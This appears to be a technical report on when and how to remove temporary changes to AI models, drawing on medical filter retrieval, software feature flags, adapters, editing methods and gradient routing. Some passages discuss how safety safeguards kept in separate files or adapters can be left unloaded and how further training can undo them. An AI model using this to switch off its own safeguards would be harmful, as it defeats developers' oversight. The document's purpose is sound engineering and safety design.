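The embolism figures are negative because the filter prevents emboli. In the first 30 days, it prevents 32 points of harm per 100 patients and causes about 3.9. Over the next five months, it prevents only 8 points and causes about 19.4. After six months, Morales and colleagues assume the patient's temporary risk is over, so the filter prevents nothing and keeps causing harm at the same monthly rate.

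They combine these figures into a net risk score for each day t:

net risk(t) = harm caused up to day t − harm prevented up to day t − risk of removal

The score falls while the filter prevents more harm per day than it causes, then rises. The day the score is lowest is the earliest day on which doctors should consider removal.

To find that day, Morales and colleagues had to assume how the embolism risk declines from day to day, because the papers gave only totals for each period. With a gamma distribution, the minimum was between days 35 and 39, depending on whether the other harms held steady, rose or fell over time. With a triangular curve, it was between days 50 and 53. Statistical uncertainty widens the overall range to 29 to 54 days.

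They also asked six more physicians for weights. Using any one of these physicians' weights moved the minimum by at most 11 days, whereas switching to the other embolism curve moved it by 14 or 15. If the prevented emboli were spread evenly within each period, the minimum would fall on day 30 because the first period ends there. The exact day is therefore unreliable, but it is much more certain that most of the benefit comes in the first weeks while the harm keeps accumulating.

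Morales and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Most of the data came from single hospitals, and the first 30 days had the poorest coverage. Some patients already had clots, which probably exaggerates the early benefit. The calculation also starts with the filter in place, so it can't justify placing one, and it describes an average patient, not any particular one.

The risk of removal hardly affects when a filter should come out, but it does affect whether removal is worthwhile. Complications occur in 3% of removals and have a weight of 3, which comes to 9 points per 100 patients whether doctors remove the filters in the second month or the fifth. Once the risk that the filters guard against has passed, leaving them in adds about 3.9 points per 100 patients each month. On these figures, the harm avoided by removal matches the harm it causes after about ten weeks.

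Warner, Richey and colleagues (2015), in *Inferior vena cava filter retrieval provides no advantage in the average patient*, reached the opposite conclusion. They simulated the remaining life of a 60-year-old man who had received a filter within the past three months and no longer needed it. Leaving it in gave him 22.3 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, counted for less when health is poor), compared with 21.9 for removing it. The result could change if they put a different value on living with a filter. A 2020 guideline, summarised in *Laparoscopic removal of retrievable inferior vena cava filters*, still recommends removal once the risk that called for the filter has passed, unless the risk of removal outweighs its expected benefit.

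The FDA required manufacturers to collect more data, and some did so through the PRESERVE study. Johnson, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Safety and Effectiveness of Inferior Vena Cava Filters (PRESERVE)*, enrolled 1,429 patients. But Endovascular Today's *Literature highlights practical lessons from PRESERVE* points out that the study was not randomised, missed its target of 2,100 patients and did not follow unretrieved filters long enough to capture late harm, which a better removal date would depend on.

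### A removal date for a temporary patch

Suppose that a programming assistant keeps recommending a version of a software library with a security hole, and its developer adds a patch that steers users to the repaired version. At first the patch prevents 8 failures a day. As users upgrade on their own, fewer of them need the warning, and the benefit decays with a time constant of 20 days, which means that every 20 days it falls to 37% of its earlier value. The patch also causes one failure a day, for example by warning someone off a version that is perfectly safe. (All these numbers are invented.)

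On day t the patch prevents 8e^(−t/20) failures. Removal pays once that number drops below 1, which happens at

t = 20 ln 8 ≈ 42 days

The total number of failures avoided by day T, after subtracting those the patch has caused, is 160(1 − e^(−T/20)) − T.

| Day | Failures prevented that day | Net failures avoided so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 81 |
| 42 | 1.0 | 98 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 68 |
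| 160 | 0.0 | 0 |

If the developer doesn't remember to remove the patch until day 90, almost a third of the benefit is lost. By day 160, the patch has done as much harm as good.

The best removal date depends more on how fast the benefit decays than on how large it is at first. If the patch actually prevents 16 failures a day at first, the best date moves from day 41 to day 55. If the benefit decays half as fast as the developer thought, it moves to day 83. An engineer unsure of both numbers should therefore spend more effort on estimating the decay.

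Failures also differ in severity, so the FDA's staff needed to weight them. If each failure the patch prevents is three times as bad as each one it causes, the removal date becomes 20 ln 24, or about day 64.

As with filters, if removal does the same amount of harm whenever it happens, that harm doesn't change the best date for removal, but it can outweigh the benefit. Suppose the developer will retire the whole model on day 60. Leaving the patch in from day 42 until then causes about six more failures than it prevents. If removing it would cause ten failures, say by disturbing another patch, the developer should leave it in.

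To use this calculation, the developer would have to measure the failures prevented and the failures caused separately, and keep measuring them over time. The developer could do this by running fresh samples of real requests through the model twice in a test environment, with and without the patch, though someone would have to judge which answers are failures. This avoids two problems with leaving the patch off for a random tenth of users and comparing the groups. That tenth would at first suffer only about 0.8 extra failures a day, too few to give a reliable estimate quickly, and for a safety patch it may be wrong to leave anyone unprotected.

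Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, shows how hard it can be to measure harm. Users had complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, was getting worse, and engineers traced the complaints to three changes. One was an instruction to keep replies short, which had gone through weeks of internal testing without any sign of trouble. The engineers found the problem when they removed the assistant's instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that this line lowered performance by 3%. The three changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. None of them altered the model's weights, but overlapping patches that did would raise the same difficulty, and the developer would have to test removing each one separately.

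It is sometimes better to tie a change's removal to an event than to a date. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) propose temporary safety patches for use until a model's next major release. Their patch is a short series of trained vectors that the software places before every input, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. It adds 0.003% to the number of parameters in one version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The natural time to remove the patch is when the new release arrives, provided that tests show the new model no longer needs it.

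### Who should be able to remove a change

Arif and colleagues intend customers to apply the patch on their own computers. A customer could presumably also leave it off, and the model would then behave as it did before. Filters don't raise this problem in the same way, because patients can't take them out at home. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights file can alter it.

A developer therefore has to decide separately whether it should be able to remove a change and whether anyone else who holds the weights should be able to. If the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers only send requests, the others who might hold them are other companies that host the model, careless or dishonest staff, and thieves. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can hold them.

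| Change | Should the developer be able to remove it? | Should others who hold the weights be able to? |
|---|---|---|
| Factual patch | Yes | Yes, little harm follows |
| Customer's adapter | Yes, including at the customer's request | Only the customer |
| Safety safeguard | Yes, under strict control | No |
| Deletion of private data | No | No |

A factual patch is the easiest case. The developer will want to remove it if the fact changes again or the next release is correct without it. Anyone else who removes it from a downloaded copy gets an outdated answer.

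A customer's adapter may reflect confidential documents, so the customer will probably want the provider to delete it when the contract ends. The provider also needs to be able to switch it off if it makes the model misbehave. Other customers should not be able to load, alter or delete it.

Safeguards are more awkward because developers have good reason to run a model without them, to find out what it could do in the wrong hands. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that some of the dangerous-capability results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7 came from internal versions with safeguards removed. But someone could steal any stored copy of such a version. For a model with published weights, a safeguard in a separate file is a poor choice because users can choose not to load it. Merging it into the weights prevents this, although further training may still undo the safeguard,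 as it often undoes unlearning.

With private data, the developer should not be able to reverse the deletion either, which conflicts with the usual practice of keeping backups. If a company undoes a fine-tuning by restoring an older checkpoint, any records it has deleted since that checkpoint was saved come back too. To prevent this, the company has to destroy the older checkpoints or repeat the deletion on each one, and it has to plan for this before making any change whose removal depends on those checkpoints.

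Removal by the developer can also take a choice away from users. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, uses feature flags, which are switches in the code that turn a new feature on or off. *Feature Flags usage in GitLab development and operations* (rymai, 2023) describes customers who run the software on their own machines and have switched a feature off. When GitLab deletes the flag, the feature turns on and these customers can't turn it off again. Similarly, if a developer merged a patch into the next release of a model, customers who had left the patch off would lose that choice.

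### What to write down when the change is made

Feature flags are also a good source of ideas for record-keeping, because they are temporary changes that programmers often forget. In 2023 rymai counted 591 in GitLab's code, reported that flags had caused failures in the live service, and found that the checklists for managing them were often neglected. GitLab now requires each flag to have its own small file, which gives the reason for it, the change that introduced it, the release in which it began and the group that owns it. A similar entry for the library patch might look like this:

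| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Owner | Coding assistant team, shared mailing list |
| Purpose | Stop recommending a library version with a security hole |
| Base version | Hash of the weights file on which the team built the patch |
| Removal date | Day 42 after release |
| Removal trigger | Fewer than one failure prevented per day in the weekly test, or a new model release |
| Who may remove it | The developer only |
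| Dependants | One later patch, one customer's adapter |
| Method of removal | Script, tested on the day of release |
| Outcome | Open |

Each change should have a group as well as a person as its owner, since people change jobs. Chrome, Google's browser, has a similar system of flags. *Chromium Flag Ownership*, by ellyjones and avi, says that each flag must have at least one listed owner, who gets a message when the flag expires. It recommends also listing a team's mailing list so that nobody misses the message. A flag that never expires needs a written reason and approval from a separate team.

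GitLab sets a maximum lifespan of two months for flags that make a release less risky, four for unfinished work, and six for beta features and experiments. The period starts when the flag enters the main code, not when someone switches it on, which gives engineers a reason to finish quickly. Flags for running the service have no limit, but their owners must review them every 12 months.

In Chrome, flags expire by default. According to Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, a flag stops working after the release its owners have set, but engineers can temporarily revive it for two more releases. Automatic expiry resembles a dissolving filter, but has the advantage that the owner can delay it. It would suit factual patches well. With a safeguard, the model could be left unprotected if someone missed the expiry notice, so the date should prompt a review, and the safeguard should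 stay in place until someone has decided whether to remove it.

A name isn't enough to identify the base version. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat", under which the Chinese company DeepSeek offers its model, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. An engineer who knows only the name can't tell which weights to restore. A content hash, a short code that software calculates from a file, solves this problem because in practice any change to the file gives a different code. Replicate, a company that hosts models, already identifies each version this way and keeps old versions available. Good records are needed because, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, engineers can't reconstruct a training history afterwards, since repeating the training does not reliably give the same weights.

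A change's dependants are anything built on it or relying on it. GitLab warns its engineers that outside programs may check whether a flag exists and can fail when it disappears. The developer of a published model often can't know who its dependants are. For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people who answer surveys about record-keeping may well keep better records than most.

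The best time to work out how to remove a change is while the person who made it still remembers how it works. GitLab lets engineers store, alongside a feature flag, the code edits that will remove it, and a program applies them later. The equivalent for a model is a removal script that the team has already run once on a copy.

Much of the necessary software exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes MLflow, which logs training runs and keeps a registry of model versions, DVC, which identifies the exact bytes of data and model files, and Weights & Biases, which tracks experiments. It does not list recording a removal date among their functions, but a team could keep one alongside these records. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes keeping each record both in a central registry and beside the weights, so that it travels with the model. In *RoboLineage* (2026), a system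 for robot data, each record that replaces an earlier one identifies it and includes the reason. Doing the same for removal dates would let a manager see, for example, that a team had postponed the same removal five times. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a toolkit that stores each version of an adapter as a fixed snapshot, separate from the record that engineers update.

Somebody also has to maintain the register. In January 2026, a Chrome engineer reported removing about 170 entries for flags that no longer existed (Ambard, 2026, *Cleanup abandoned flags*).

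### A retrieval rate for models

With such a register, a developer could calculate the two rates that doctors use for filters. Suppose it makes 100 temporary changes, tries to remove 40 and succeeds with 37. Its technical success rate is 92.5% (37 of 40), and its retrieval rate is 37% (37 of 100).

A low retrieval rate isn't necessarily bad, so the developer also has to account for the other 63 changes. The *Spanish multicenter real-life registry of retrievable vena cava filters* accounted for all 82 of its 356 filters that stayed in: 41 patients still needed theirs, 24 had died, and doctors could not remove the other 17. In the invented example, the 63 might consist of 3 failed removals, 20 changes that have not reached their removal date, 15 on models since retired, 10 deliberately made permanent, and 15 overdue changes that nobody has looked at. Those last 15 are the ones to worry about,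 and neither rate shows how many there are.

The developer should publish the raw counts and keep the 10 permanent changes in the denominator. Otherwise it could raise its retrieval rate by declaring every forgotten patch permanent. It should also measure removals over a fixed period, such as the share of changes removed within 90 days, because a team that has just made many patches would otherwise look negligent.

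Public records make it possible to count how many feature flags are added and removed. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) counted 3,442 flags added and 3,038 removed over about five years of GitLab's code history. In Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, the figures were 603 and 448. Half of the removed flags had lasted more than 185 days in GitLab and 734 days in Kubernetes. The counts are somewhat inflated because Kubernetes programmers once alphabetized their list of flags, which the method counted as more than a hundred additions and removals.

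Deleting a flag also differs from taking out a filter, because programmers usually keep the feature and remove only the option to switch it off. The equivalent for a model is merging an adapter into the base weights. GitLab's 88% is therefore closer to the share of temporary arrangements that somebody has either removed or made permanent. A register for models should record these as different outcomes.

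No AI developer appears to publish a retrieval rate for temporary changes. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight had a public change log, but only two used it to flag changes relevant to safety, and only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. They scored the companies on 29 questions, none of which was about removing temporary changes.

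Anthropic's account of its Claude Code problems shows more about how long changes lasted than a typical change log does, because it gives dates. A lower default for how long the model reasons was in place for 34 days, from 4 March to 7 April, and the instruction to keep replies short was in place for four. But the company wrote about these changes because users had complained and engineers had then reversed or fixed them. Like the European filter registry, the account leaves out every case that nobody revisited.

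## Keeping a change in a separate adapter

A developer who has set a removal date still needs a way to remove the change, and the simplest is to keep it separate from the model from the start. An unmerged adapter on a frozen base model is the closest counterpart to a retrievable filter, because the software can skip the adapter and leave the base unchanged. Dwell time also matters less for an adapter, because the frozen weights don't change over time, whereas tissue can close over a filter's hook within months.

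Engineers already rely on being able to switch an adapter off in ordinary work. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a model to favour some answers over others, repeatedly compares the model with an earlier version of itself. PyTorch's documentation for *disable_adapter*, a function in a training library, suggests temporarily switching the adapter off and using the base model for the comparison.

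The software can also decide separately for each request. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, a guide to the company's adapter software, shows a single batch of nine sentences in which three go through a French adapter, three through a German one and three through the base model alone. A developer could withdraw a patch from one customer in the same way and leave it on for everyone else. (This ease is a drawback for safeguards and for unlearning, which other people should not be able to switch off.)

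Switching the adapter off restores the base only if nothing outside the adapter has changed. Layers often have bias terms, numbers that they add after the multiplication, and an engineer can choose to train these along with the adapter. Hugging Face warns that the model will then differ from the base even with the adapter off. Some ways of setting an adapter's starting values also alter the base weights before training begins. PiSSA, for example, moves part of W₀ into the adapter, so switching the adapter off also removes that part of the original model. An engineer who saved the starting values B₀ and A₀ can fix this by computing the change made in training, BA − B₀A₀, and using it as an ordinary adapter on the original base.

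Switching off an adapter also leaves behind a cache of results computed with it. While a model works through a long conversation, the software stores intermediate results for the earlier words so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Those results depend on the adapter, and the guide calls such a cache "tainted" and unfit for the base model. Someone who switches an adapter off mid-conversation therefore has to clear the cache too.

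### Why developers merge

An unmerged adapter adds little arithmetic, only 0.39% more multiplications for the rank-8 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The added delay can be proportionally larger, because graphics processors are fastest at a few large jobs and adapters add many small ones. Hu and colleagues measured the delay for an older kind of adapter, which inserts extra layers that have to run one after another. GPT-2 Medium processed a single short input in 19.8 milliseconds without these layers and in 23.9 or 25.8 with them, depending on the design. With 32 longer inputs at a time, the increase was only 2% to 3%.

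LoRA's extra term can run alongside W₀x, so it should slow the model less than those layers do. Hugging Face still recommends merging for some models, especially mixture-of-experts models, in which each word passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Hugging Face's software computes the adapter's contribution for every expert, including those the model doesn't use for that word, which can slow the model substantially.

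Merging removes the delay, since W₀ + BA is a single matrix of the same size as W₀. However, a merged model can't share its base with others. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes if they share one base, and 35 terabytes as full copies. A server also can't process requests for different merged versions in one batch. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system for serving thousands of unmerged adapters from the same base.

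A company with many customers therefore has a commercial reason to keep their adapters separate. That reason doesn't apply to a temporary patch that every user needs. The patch runs on every request, so keeping it separate adds the most delay overall, and the developer gains nothing from being able to mix it with other adapters. So developers may be most tempted to merge the changes that they most need to be able to remove.

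### Adding and subtracting in bfloat16

To undo a merge, Hu and colleagues say, one can recover W₀ by subtracting BA. That is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Between 1 and 2, the numbers it can represent are 0.0078125 apart. Between 0.5 and 1 they are 0.00390625 apart. Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003:

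| Step | Exact result | Stored in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Merge: 1.0 + 0.003 | 1.003 | 1.0 |
| Subtract: 1.0 − 0.003 | 0.997 | 0.99609375 |

The merge leaves this weight at 1.0, because that is the nearest number available. The subtraction then moves it below 1.0, where the available numbers are closer together, so the engineer's attempt to restore the weight makes it wrong.

This example is an awkward case because the spacing changes exactly at 1.0. Where the spacing is even, the merge is off by at most half a step, and the subtraction normally rounds back to the original number. Errors can occur when the merged weight lands in a range with different spacing. A small weight can lose its last digits if the adapter adds a much larger number, because the spacing is coarser around the sum. Many weights would probably come back correctly, but a large model has billions of them, and a single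 wrong one rules out exact restoration.

Saving a copy of the base avoids the error, because the engineer can load W₀ from the file without subtracting anything. Hugging Face's software also has a command that unmerges an adapter and, according to the guide, returns the base model. A developer who needs exact restoration should still compare the hash of the result with that of the original file.

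The saved base also helps when there are several changes. In the earlier example, a company wanted to remove its January fine-tuning but keep its February edit. If both changes are adapters and the company kept the files, it can load the base and add the February adapter alone. This works only if the engineers trained the February adapter with the January one switched off.

Rounding can also erase the change itself. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) merged a deliberately small adapter into bfloat16 weights, and most of the update disappeared. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) reports a more extreme case with four-bit weights, where the typical change to a weight was 45 to 200 times too small to move it to the next available value. After ordinary merging, the two models tested scored 75.6% and 74.4%, close to the 74.0% and 73.9% they scored without the adapter. If a developer merged a patch this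 way, the register would list a change that is mostly missing from the model.

With larger updates, the merged model works but behaves slightly differently. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 trained checkpoints before and after merging into bfloat16. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a merged version if it gave the same answer as the unmerged one on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and its three main scores moved by no more than 0.02. Only three passed. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and the researchers went back to unmerged adapters for nearly all their results. In a forum thread, *Model merging leads to different output*, a user found that only about 10% of a model's final values were identical after merging, and was told that some loss of precision is inevitable. Developers should therefore test a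 patch in the form they will release.

### SoLA, one adapter for each edit

One adapter can hold a whole fine-tuning, but factual edits arrive one at a time, and a developer may want to remove the fortieth and keep the other ninety-nine. Training a single adapter on each new edit in turn works badly. When Yu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MELO*, tried this on a question-answering task, the adapter scored 0.26 on the edited questions, because each new edit damaged the earlier ones. (The score, called F1, measures how far the words of two answers overlap, and 1 is perfect.)

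Luo and colleagues avoid this in SoLA, their March 2026 method that gives every edit its own adapter and key. It works as follows.

1. The software adds a new rank-4 adapter to a few layers near the end of the model. The base and all earlier adapters stay frozen.
2. It runs the question through the model and saves the hidden state of the last token, the vector that represents the final word or piece of a word at that point in the model. This vector is the key. If the edit comes with several example questions, each gets a key that leads to the same adapter.
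3. It trains the adapter until the model gives the new answer, then freezes the adapter and its keys for good.
4. When a user asks something, the first edited layer computes the same kind of vector for the user's question and finds the nearest key. If the distance is below 0.01, that key's adapter switches on in all the edited layers. Otherwise the model uses only its base weights.
5. To remove the edit, the engineer deletes its keys.

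No later edit changes an existing key or adapter. Deleting an edit's keys should therefore leave the model behaving as if nobody had made the edit, whatever the order of the edits. Luo and colleagues demonstrate this on five questions:

| Question about | Base model | After the edit | Key deleted? | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the 1905 Tsetserleg earthquake | 20 February 1905 | 9 July 1905 | Yes | 20 February 1905 |
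| Constellation of Nu Cancri | Hydra | Cancer | Yes | Hydra |
| Date of the 2015 Bahrain Grand Prix | 6 April 2017 | 19 April 2015 | Yes | 6 April 2017 |
| Position of Charles-Joseph Coursol | Positioning | Mayor of Montreal | Yes | Positioning |
| Actor in *Blow Dry* | Jim Carrey | Alan Rickman | No | Alan Rickman |

All four removals worked, and the edit that stayed was unharmed. But four removals is a very small sample. If one removal in four failed, four successes in a row would still happen about a third of the time. The method's design is a better reason to trust it, because the model has no way to reach the adapter without a key. A more demanding test would delete several hundred edits out of thousands and check both the deleted and the remaining ones, including with reworded questions.

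Such a test might give unexpected results where keys are close together. Suppose a question lies within 0.01 of two keys, P and Q, and P is nearer. If the engineer deletes P, Q becomes the nearest key and its adapter switches on. The removal is still correct, because Q's adapter would have switched on if P had never existed, but an engineer who expected the base model's answer wouldn't get it.

### Whether SoLA was the first reversible method

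Luo and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier method could roll back edits in this way, but Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had described one more than three years before, in *Aging with GRACE* (2022). GRACE also leaves the base weights alone and stores its edits under keys. Each key has a radius and a trained vector. If a question's hidden state falls within the radius, the software replaces one layer's output with the vector. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that because the edits sit in a detachable list, they "can easily be undone without impacting the model". *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), which also came before SoLA, reverses edits made directly in the shared weights.

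SoLA does isolate each edit better than GRACE. If a new edit in GRACE lies near an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE only widens that key's radius. On the question-answering task, 1,000 edits were stored under 137 keys, so deleting one key would undo about seven edits on average. Some of these are probably rewordings of the same question, which an engineer would want to remove together, but GRACE doesn't keep the edits under a key separate.

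If the nearby key has a different answer, GRACE shrinks that key's radius. Suppose an old key has a radius of 3 and a conflicting edit arrives at a distance of 4. GRACE gives both keys a radius of 2, half the distance between them. If the engineer later deletes the new key, the old one keeps its radius of 2. A rewording at a distance of 2.5 from the old key, which used to trigger the old edit, now gets the base model's answer. Deleting the new key therefore doesn't undo its effect on the old edit, although the engineer could avoid this by recording the old radius before each change.

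MELO, which came between the two, uses LoRA blocks and groups its keys into clusters. A block can hold a batch of 100 edits, so deleting the block removes all of them. MELO can also remove edits unintentionally. When a new edit conflicts with a cluster, the software shrinks the cluster and deletes any earlier edits that now fall outside it. Yu and colleagues found that larger starting radii for the clusters caused more conflicts and more lost edits.

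### When the wrong adapter switches on

In all three methods, the base weights stay frozen. If an edited model gets worse at unrelated questions, the cause must be a key that matches something it shouldn't. This makes routing errors easy to measure. In one common test, a model sorts US Supreme Court documents into 11 topics. The edits teach it how the court's later documents were classified, and the model should still give the original documents their old labels.

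| Method | Accuracy on edited documents | Accuracy on original documents |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| MELO | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| SoLA | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Before the edits, GRACE's model scored 0.99 on the original documents, so routing errors cost it 18 points. (Luo and colleagues' main results table seems to have these two headings the wrong way round, since it reverses the figures in Hartvigsen and colleagues' paper. The SoLA figures here come from their test of different ranks, where the headings look right.)

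The radius or threshold determines which kind of error is more common. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a wide radius helped GRACE recognise rewordings but also made it interfere with more unrelated questions. SoLA uses the same threshold for every key. Luo and colleagues plot five questions with their rewordings to show that rewordings stay close to the original, and each group forms its own cluster. The plot shows which questions are nearest to each other, but not whether a rewording comes within 0.01 of the key.

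The key must also come from a suitable part of the model. Yu and colleagues took keys from three different layers, and MELO interfered with far more unrelated questions when it used the first one. The early layers mostly capture surface patterns, so two questions with similar wording can look alike there even if they ask for different facts. Keys that move also cause errors. MELO's clusters shift as new edits arrive, and Luo and colleagues found that the more often they shifted, the more questions received the wrong adapter.

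Routing errors can also make a failed removal look successful. If a reworded question never triggered the edit, the model will give the old answer whether or not the edit has been removed. Engineers should therefore check a removal with questions whose answers they have seen the edit change.

### LARA, a change with adjustable strength

Keys switch a change fully on or off. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, published in July, describe a change whose strength the developer can adjust while the model is in use. Their modules leave the weight matrices alone and act on the residual stream, the running vector h that each layer reads and adds to. At a few chosen layers, the software computes

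h ← h + γ W↑W↓ LN(h)

Here LN rescales the vector to a standard size, W↓ reduces it to 128 numbers and W↑ expands it again. The formula omits a fixed scaling factor, which is 1 in these experiments. The developer sets γ. When γ is 1 the model behaves as trained, and when it is 0 the calculation is bit-for-bit identical to the base model's.

Ekin and colleagues trained such modules on computer code, using a model with 1.5 billion weights, and measured perplexity on code held back from training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

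| γ | Six modules | One module |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

A developer could use γ to withdraw a patch over several days and stop if failures rise. But with six modules, half strength still gives about 92% of the improvement in perplexity, so most of the effect would disappear in the second half of the withdrawal. Ekin and colleagues caution that they measured only perplexity and do not claim that a half-strength change behaves usefully.

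They present adjustable strength as something that LoRA lacks, which is true only of a merged adapter. With an unmerged adapter, the software can adjust the strength by computing W₀x + γBAx, and Hugging Face's software already lets engineers give each adapter a weight when combining several.

More distinctively, nobody can merge a LARA module into the model's weights. Its correction depends on the rescaled vector at that point in the model, so no fixed addition to a weight matrix would reproduce it. Using the module therefore always requires extra computation, which is under 0.2% of the model's total in these experiments. Being unable to merge the module could be useful for a temporary patch, because a colleague who wants a faster model can't make the patch permanent that way.

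### Adapters that depend on each other

Ekin and colleagues also loaded seven sets of modules onto one base, with a small trained router that weights each set's influence on every token. The sets added 33 megabytes to a model that takes up about 3 gigabytes of memory. The router gave the right modules 96% of the weight on mathematics and 94% on medicine. It was worse at distinguishing two sets trained on similar code. On text meant for one of them, it gave that set only 56% of the weight and the other about a third.

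This did little harm while both were present, because either set can handle code. Removing the first set would be less simple. Its files are easy to delete, but it has been handling part of the second set's work, and the router would have to send that part elsewhere. Ekin and colleagues expect that developers can add or replace one set without retraining the others, but have not tested this.

Similar problems arise when a developer applies several adapters at once by adding their updates together, which *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) describes as the direct way to combine them. If the adapters remain in separate files, the developer can still remove any one of them exactly. But their effects on the model's answers don't simply add up, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it, so testing two adapters together doesn't show how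 either behaves alone. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) notes that combining LoRA-trained models often makes them considerably worse, and more so than combining fully fine-tuned models.

A worse mistake is to average the matrices A and B themselves. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out what happens. With equal shares, the result is

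¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms multiply one adapter's B by the other's A, and they belong to neither task. A developer who keeps only the averaged matrices cannot recover either original adapter.

Later training creates a dependence that is harder to notice. Suppose that, for some input, the base model produces the number 10 and a temporary patch adds 3. Another team then trains a second adapter to reach 15 with the patch switched on, so it learns to add 2. When the developer removes the patch, the result is 12. If the second adapter had been trained without the patch, it would have learned to add 5, and the result would be 15. Removing the patch leaves the base weights as they were, but it doesn't undo the patch's effect on the second adapter.

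Dwell time therefore matters here too. The adapter gets no harder to remove, but the longer it is active, the more later work the developer may have built on it. The safest practice is to switch temporary patches off while training anything that should outlast them. If that isn't possible, the team should list the new adapter as a dependant in the patch's register entry and plan to retrain it after removing the patch.

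### Changes that don't fit in an adapter

Low rank is rarely a problem for a narrow task. Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million numbers beside RoBERTa, an older language model, and got an average score of 87.2 on a set of language tests. Earlier researchers had reported 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million weights. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough on some tasks. A higher rank doesn't always help. In Luo and colleagues' test on the court documents, accuracy on the edits rose from 0.84 at rank 1 to 0.95 at rank 4, then fell to 0.71 at rank 10, which they attributed to overfitting.

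Broader changes are harder to keep separate. For one type of adapter, meant for further training on a whole new subject area, Hugging Face advises merging the adapter into the model and then training the merged model to follow instructions. This may produce a better model, but the later training then depends on a change that is no longer separate.

Adapters that switch on only for particular questions also leave the answers to related questions unchanged. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes a model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID. The model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same, although it should now be swine flu. The developer could add another edit for that question, and more for everything else that follows from the new fact, but each edit would need its own key, and the developer would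 have to remove them all together to undo the change.

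## Training removable modules into a model from the start

An adapter holds something a model learned after pretraining, the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict billions of words of text. Most of what a language model knows, including anything that could help someone make a weapon, comes from pretraining. Ordinary pretraining spreads that knowledge across the weights, so there is no separate part to remove. A developer who may later want to remove a model's knowledge of virology, for example, has to make the model store that knowledge in one place during pretraining.

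Gradient routing does this by using a label on each piece of training text to decide which weights the text may change. In ordinary training, the software adjusts every weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the error. With gradient routing, the software first sets some gradients to zero. Suppose a shared weight is 0.50, a weight in the virology region is 0.20, and a page about viruses would move them to 0.47 and 0.25. The software blocks only the first change, so the weights become 0.50 and 0.25. Both weights still help predict the page, so the virology region can build on what the rest of the model has learned about English and chemistry.

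Deleting the virology region can't produce exactly the model that training without the virology texts would have produced, because the shared weights developed differently with the region present. The developer can only hope that the two models behave alike.

### Early versions

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) added extra neurons (intermediate values that a layer computes) to a model, routed selected text to them and deleted them after training. In a test on children's stories, they aimed to remove what the model learned from every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When they labelled only some of those stories, their method removed more of this knowledge than data filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of training. But the model also got worse at the other stories.

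In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion weights, the researchers routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the virology neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) more on general web text, by 1.94, than on virology text, by 1.69. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text. After the repair and a brief relearning test on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text than before the deletion, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

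Much of the later work aimed to reduce this damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) describes selective gradient masking, in which the software computes every gradient normally and only then discards the ones that should not be applied. The 2024 method blocked the error signal partway through the model, which also distorted the updates to other weights. Selective gradient masking also sets the removable weights to zero whenever the model trains on text labelled as safe, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. When the text has no clear label, training updates all the weights.

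They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving a small part of each layer for biology. After they deleted those parts, the model was worse at biology than one trained without the biology articles, and worse even than one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. It needed 350 steps of further training to regain the lost biology, as many as the model trained without all four subjects, whereas a model that had unlearned biology after training needed 50. The method carried a penalty equivalent to 5% to 6% of the training compute.

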